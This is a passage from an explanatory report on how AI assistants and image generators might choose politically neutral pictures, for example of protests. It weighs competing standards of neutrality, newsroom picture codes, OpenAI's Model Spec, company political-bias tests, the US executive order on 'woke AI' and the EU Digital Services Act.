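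The system can choose at random, showing a violent picture to 5 percent of users. Across a million users the mix is then correct, but 50,000 people see a violent picture with no sign that it is unusual. One way to measure the error is to treat each picture as an estimate of the share of violence, with a peaceful picture counting as 0 percent and a violent one as 100 percent. Anyone who sees a peaceful picture is then off by 5 percentage points and anyone who sees a violent one is off by 95, so the average error is 9.5 points. Showing everyone a peaceful picture would cut the average error to 5 points but hide the violence completely.

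Choosing at random works better when no kind of picture is much more common than the others. Suppose 45 percent of the people in some occupation are women, and users ask a generator to draw one worker. If it always draws a man, the share of women in each picture is off by 45 points. If it draws a woman 45 percent of the time, the average error rises only to 49.5 points, and some users see women.

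A system can show several pictures instead of one. A set of four is too small to match a 5 percent share of violent pictures, but the system could include one violent picture in every fifth set. The overall mix would still be right, and no user's set would be off by more than 20 points, compared with up to 95 for a single picture. The drawbacks are that several pictures take up more space on a phone screen and that the first one gets extra attention.

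The system can decline to show a picture. This avoids adding a frame, but people still have a picture in mind, and in the example it comes from news coverage in which 40 percent of photographs show violence. The system also has to decline evenly, since refusing only one side's requests would slant its output overall.

Finally, it can explain the choice. A caption could give the proportion that the picture can't show, such as "Violence broke out at 50 of 1,000 demonstrations; this photograph shows one of the other 950." The AI label in AlDahoul and colleagues' studies had no detectable effect, but it didn't include such a figure. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people who know about the bias, so a caption that only disclosed a slant would probably help less than one with the numbers. No published experiment appears to have tested a caption with such numbers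 on news photographs.

When a question is about what usually happens, several pictures with a caption seem best. If there is room for only one, a picture of the most common kind of scene, with a caption giving the share of the other kinds, would mislead the fewest people. This requires a reliable count of each kind, which the company won't have for most subjects.

### Is neutrality possible at all?

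Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible. In their view, nobody can avoid taking some kind of position on a political topic, and the idea of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate view halfway between left and right is also a political view. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because an action's consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

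They add two technical reasons. AI models learn from data and ratings that carry the biases of the people who produced them. And because a model's output varies at random, a model that is neutral on average could still give a biased answer, which is the same difficulty a single picture presents.

Some of these points matter less for images than for policy, because an auditor can count violent pictures without knowing what the company intended or how viewers will vote. The argument about doing nothing still applies, because omitting the picture leaves the existing impression in place. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept that they rest on particular values. Tolerance is one such value, and few people who want balanced protest pictures would object to it.

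The demonstration example shows more directly why a set can't always be neutral in every sense. The three standards require 5, 40 and 50 percent violent pictures, and one set of ten can't match all three. The standards would not conflict if half of all demonstrations were violent and half of the photographs showed violence, because five violent pictures would then satisfy all three.

Fisher and colleagues reply that neutrality can be approximate, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz that it "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight techniques, including refusing, presenting all reasonable viewpoints and openly labelling a system's biases. They also tested some models, now old, on US political questions. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 percent.

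"Closer to neutral" has a definite meaning only after someone has chosen a standard. Cutting the violent pictures in a set of ten from four to two brings the set closer to the facts (5 percent violent) but takes it further from the available pictures (40 percent) and from an even split (50 percent). Even so, a set with eight violent pictures is further from all three targets than a set with five, so an auditor can call it slanted without deciding which target is right. The choice of target matters mainly for sets with five or fewer violent pictures.

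#### Approval from both sides

A rival definition avoids choosing a target share. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, call a response neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from opposing groups while keeping their approval equal. They choose the response with the smallest gap in approval between the groups from the Pareto frontier, the set of responses that cannot gain approval from one group without losing it from the other.

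Suppose 80 percent of one side and 40 percent of the other approve of response A. The figures are 65 and 62 percent for response B, and 50 and 50 percent for response C. C is perfectly balanced, but B has higher approval on both sides, so C is not on the frontier. B is the neutral choice because its approval is more even than A's.

Stray and colleagues recorded which side 7,434 Americans took on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate text answers on those issues. On every issue, at least one answer won high approval from both sides. The most frequent winner gave each side a short paragraph, and the two sides' approval of it differed by less than 5 percent on average. Its approval was less than 10 percent lower than that of an answer that took the participant's side, which suggests that a company would lose little approval by not mirroring its users. The default answers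 from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from the liberal side, while Grok's did not.

This is good evidence that people who disagree about an issue can agree on an answer. It shows that equal approval is a workable target for a company, though it doesn't refute Fisher and colleagues, since choosing to seek equal approval is itself a value judgement.

Approval doesn't show that an answer is accurate, however. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. Participants' ratings for approval, bias, fairness and inclusion also rose and fell together, so the study can't separate a fair answer from one that people merely liked. With pictures, both sides might approve of a set of ten photographs that includes five violent scenes if both overestimate how often demonstrations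 turn violent. Running the same test on sets of photographs would be straightforward and would show whether pictures allow the same agreement as text.

### Choosing a standard for each use

Experts who write rules for text answers have reached a similar position. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, they found no single scale for neutrality, so they built a flowchart that sorts a request by type and then applies the rules for that type. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI news reporting, uses the same approach, and experts labeled about 300 request-answer pairs to calibrate its AI judge. Neither claims that its definition of neutrality is the only one or the best. Image requests need the same sorting, since ten pictures of burning cars are a fair answer to one request and a bad answer to another.

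When a user specifies what to show, the system should show it, unless the request assumes something false. For example, a request for photographs of "the riots that destroyed the city centre" needs a correction if the city centre is intact.

When a user asks what something is usually like, the mix of pictures should match the real proportions, counted in a stated unit. This is the strongest standard for news, but it can't be applied where nobody has counted. A company could count demonstrations, but it would struggle to work out what share of a politician's facial expressions are smiles.

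Equal space or balanced approval is better when the question is about values and the facts are not in dispute. For example, an assistant asked whether to cut police budgets could show armed officers and burned shops side by side. Each scene illustrates an argument in that debate, so the viewer has no reason to read them as a sample of what happens at demonstrations.

Checking whether a set matches the available pictures is still a useful test for engineers and auditors of search rankings. Checking whether a set reveals a preference for one side, or whether it changes opinions, is still useful as a warning. A company could run the last two tests before a launch and look closely at any subject that fails, but it shouldn't tune its system to pass them, because the easiest way to pass is to show uninformative pictures.

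## Neutrality in editorial codes, company policy and law

Newsrooms wrote rules for pictures long before AI companies did. Their strictest rules concern altering a photograph. Choosing between two unaltered photographs falls under a looser duty of fairness, which editors apply by judgement.

### Newsroom picture codes

The Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, forbids its staff to digitally add anything to a photograph or remove anything from it, but they may crop it and make small adjustments to its tones. In January 2014, AP cut ties with a freelance photographer who had edited a colleague's video camera out of the corner of a picture of a Syrian rebel fighter. If the photographer had stepped to one side or cropped that corner off, viewers would have seen much the same scene and AP would probably not have objected.

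The roof and street photographs of the march would both pass AP's rule. The rule doesn't match any of the six standards because it covers one picture at a time, while they apply to a set of pictures. Its great advantage is that an editor can enforce it by comparing the published file with the camera's original.

The BBC's editorial guidelines go further, because their requirement of "due impartiality" covers all the broadcaster's output, including pictures. "Due" means adequate and appropriate to the subject, which doesn't require equal shares for every view. Of the six standards, the closest is matching the facts, with room for the main opinions where people disagree about values. In 2007 the BBC's governing body published a report called *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel*, whose title reflects the idea that most disputes have more than two sides. Due impartiality avoids the false balance of an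 even split, but it leaves the weighting to editors, so two editors could choose different pictures of the same march and both comply.

The BBC can also balance its coverage over time, using a calm picture of a protest one evening and a violent one the next. This works for regular viewers but does little for someone who asks an AI assistant about a protest once and sees one photograph.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

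OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these values.

OpenAI's models should approach questions objectively by default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. This is a narrow form of the standard of following the request, since it counts only what the user wrote. If OpenAI applied it to pictures, an assistant would not be allowed to choose the picture of the burning cars because it guessed that the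 user is a Republican.

An earlier version came closer to addressing framing. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the February 2025 text: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". That version also described selective emphasis and omission as ways of steering a user, which is nearly Entman's definition of framing, but it prohibited them as means of pursuing an agenda. A photograph of riot shields that comes first because it scores highest for the word "protest" serves nobody's agenda, so such a rule might not cover it.

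OpenAI defends putting the user's intent first by warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz finds the updated Model Spec similar in philosophy to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Choosing one photograph for a neutral question about a partly violent march is a difficult case, because the user has expressed no preference and any photograph will favour some interpretation of the march.

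OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Company tests of political even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describe detailed tests of the companies' own models for political neutrality. Both tests use written requests and grade written answers.

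| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | About 500: 100 topics, each worded from five political positions | 1,350 pairs from opposing sides, on 150 topics |
| What the grader looked for | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, voicing political opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Equally helpful answers to both sides, mention of opposing views, refusals |
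| Main grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main result | GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier OpenAI models | Even-handedness of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% and 94% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 |
| Pictures | Not tested; web search also left out | Not tested |

OpenAI's grader in effect requires equal space, penalising an answer that emphasises one perspective where several are legitimate, unless the user asked for one side. Anthropic's main measure is closer to equal quality, since a model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other. Anthropic has also trained Claude towards a third standard, not revealing a side, by rewarding traits such as answering so that someone could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

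An assistant could do well on both tests and still illustrate its answers unfairly. Suppose it writes equally careful answers about the marches for migrants' rights and for border controls, but shows a peaceful crowd with the first and a scuffle with the second. Graders who see only the text would find nothing wrong. OpenAI left web search out of its test because search relies on separate systems for retrieving and choosing sources, and those systems presumably also supply the photographs. Six weeks after publishing the test, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would put more web images in its answers.

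An auditor could easily extend the tests to pictures. One of OpenAI's topics is the US border, with five wordings that range from a question about "racist border militarization" to one that begins "Our country is being invaded". The auditor could send each wording to ChatGPT many times and record which photographs came back. If the wording hostile to migrants returned crowds and the sympathetic one returned close-ups of women and children, ChatGPT would be mirroring the user, which OpenAI's own standard rules out.

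#### How far to trust the scores

OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses are not about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 0.5 percent of responses were political, about the share of US Claude conversations that concerned elections or voting, up to 2 percent of the political responses could be biased without contradicting OpenAI's estimate.

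Anthropic's ranking of its rivals is also uncertain. It ran the Claude models with their system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, but ran GPT-5 without one. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can appreciably change the results. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest without a system prompt, so the lack of one may not have hurt GPT-5 much.

Claude and GPT-5 agreed 92 percent of the time when they graded the same answers for even-handedness, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar exercise. The grading is therefore consistent, but two models can miss the same things. Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions, so anyone can repeat the test with a different grader.

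Both companies had a commercial reason to look neutral. Fortune (2025) placed Anthropic's announcement in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Another approach is to ask users whether they perceive a slant. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral and more trusted. Asking users resembles the test of approval from both sides, and it means the company doesn't judge its own neutrality. Perception is a weaker guide to slant in pictures, though, because people in Gasparyan and Sirotkina's study were poor at guessing which outlets had used a photograph.

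#### Tests of image generators

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with its image tools. OpenAI tested the safety of ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce images that violate its policies, in categories such as violence and sexual content. Such tests can miss political slant, because a slanted set of images may contain none that violates a policy. For example, a generator that responded to every request for a protest with a bloodless confrontation with police would pass, even if protests rarely look like that.

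### The US order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) developed in line with two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of such a dogma.

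Two of the three cases that the order gives as reasons for acting involve images. In the first, a model changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Founding Fathers or the Pope when asked to draw them, which matches the complaints about Gemini in 2024. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races. An auditor would use paired requests like these, and here the slant shows in which ones the model refuses.

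Yet the order defines an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses", so a standalone image generator falls outside it. Chatbots that also generate images are harder to classify. Prompt revision is also harder to classify, because the model that rewrites the request produces text but the user sees only a picture.

Truth-seeking corresponds to matching the facts of the world. Ideological neutrality is partly about following the request, because developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgements unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. Hidden rewriting that added a political slant would break this rule if the developer intended the slant. But much of the skew in pictures is unintended. For example, guidance can turn a small majority of disorderly protest scenes into a large one even when the developer intended no slant.

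The two principles can also conflict. The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the faults of DEI. Suppose a generator draws nearly every doctor as a white man, and a developer retunes it to match the people who actually work as doctors. The change makes the pictures more accurate, which truth-seeking seems to call for, but it also deliberately alters racial and sexual representation, which the passage on DEI seems to condemn.

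#### The guidance to agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on December 11, 2025, requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for LLMs. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The guidance lapses after two years (on December 11, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert) unless the office's director decides otherwise.

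The guidance has only one sentence on image generators. It says agencies buying tools for "image, voice, or multimodal generation" must use the guidance to shape their demands for documents "where practicable". Agencies don't have to test any images. Still, some of the documents they may request for LLMs would help with an image audit, including the system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and the results of tests with paired political prompts.

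Supporters can argue that the order is restrained because it applies only to government purchases and states that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market. Vendors can satisfy its neutrality principle partly by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, which is sensible when people disagree about what is neutral.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. Agencies have to amend those contracts only to the extent practicable, and before extending them at the latest. Brookings asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice. If an agency requests a picture of "a nurse" for a leaflet, the picture has to show a person of some sex, age and skin colour, and the agency cannot tell from the order which choice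 would be dogma.

### The EU's duty to assess risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, whoever their customers are. These risks include "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The companies must also consider how their recommender systems and other algorithms contribute to the risks, and reduce the risks they find. These requirements apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in April 2023.

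Image-ranking algorithms can affect civic discourse, so the duty plausibly covers them. The law doesn't limit the risk to false content. Because it focuses on effects, it is closest to the standard of leaving opinions unchanged, but it doesn't treat every change of opinion as harm or prescribe a mix of pictures.

In practice, the Commission's concern about election images has centred on fabricated ones. In May 2024 it demanded information from Microsoft about Bing's chatbot and image generator, citing the risk that false answers and deepfakes could mislead voters. Its 2024 election guidelines ask platforms to label realistic synthetic images. It is unclear whether any company's risk assessment has examined biased selection of genuine photographs.

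The duty's main appeal is that it is broad enough to cover a feature such as pictures in AI answers without a new law. Critics worry that a phrase as vague as "negative effects on civic discourse" could push companies to suppress lawful speech. The companies also write their own assessments, although independent auditors must check their compliance each year.

Another part of the law may prove more useful for image selection. Since October 29, 2025, researchers vetted by national regulators have been able to apply for a company's internal data to study systemic risks. A researcher could ask Google for the candidate pictures and scores behind its results for a list of protests, to find out whether a slant came from the ranking or from the photographs available.
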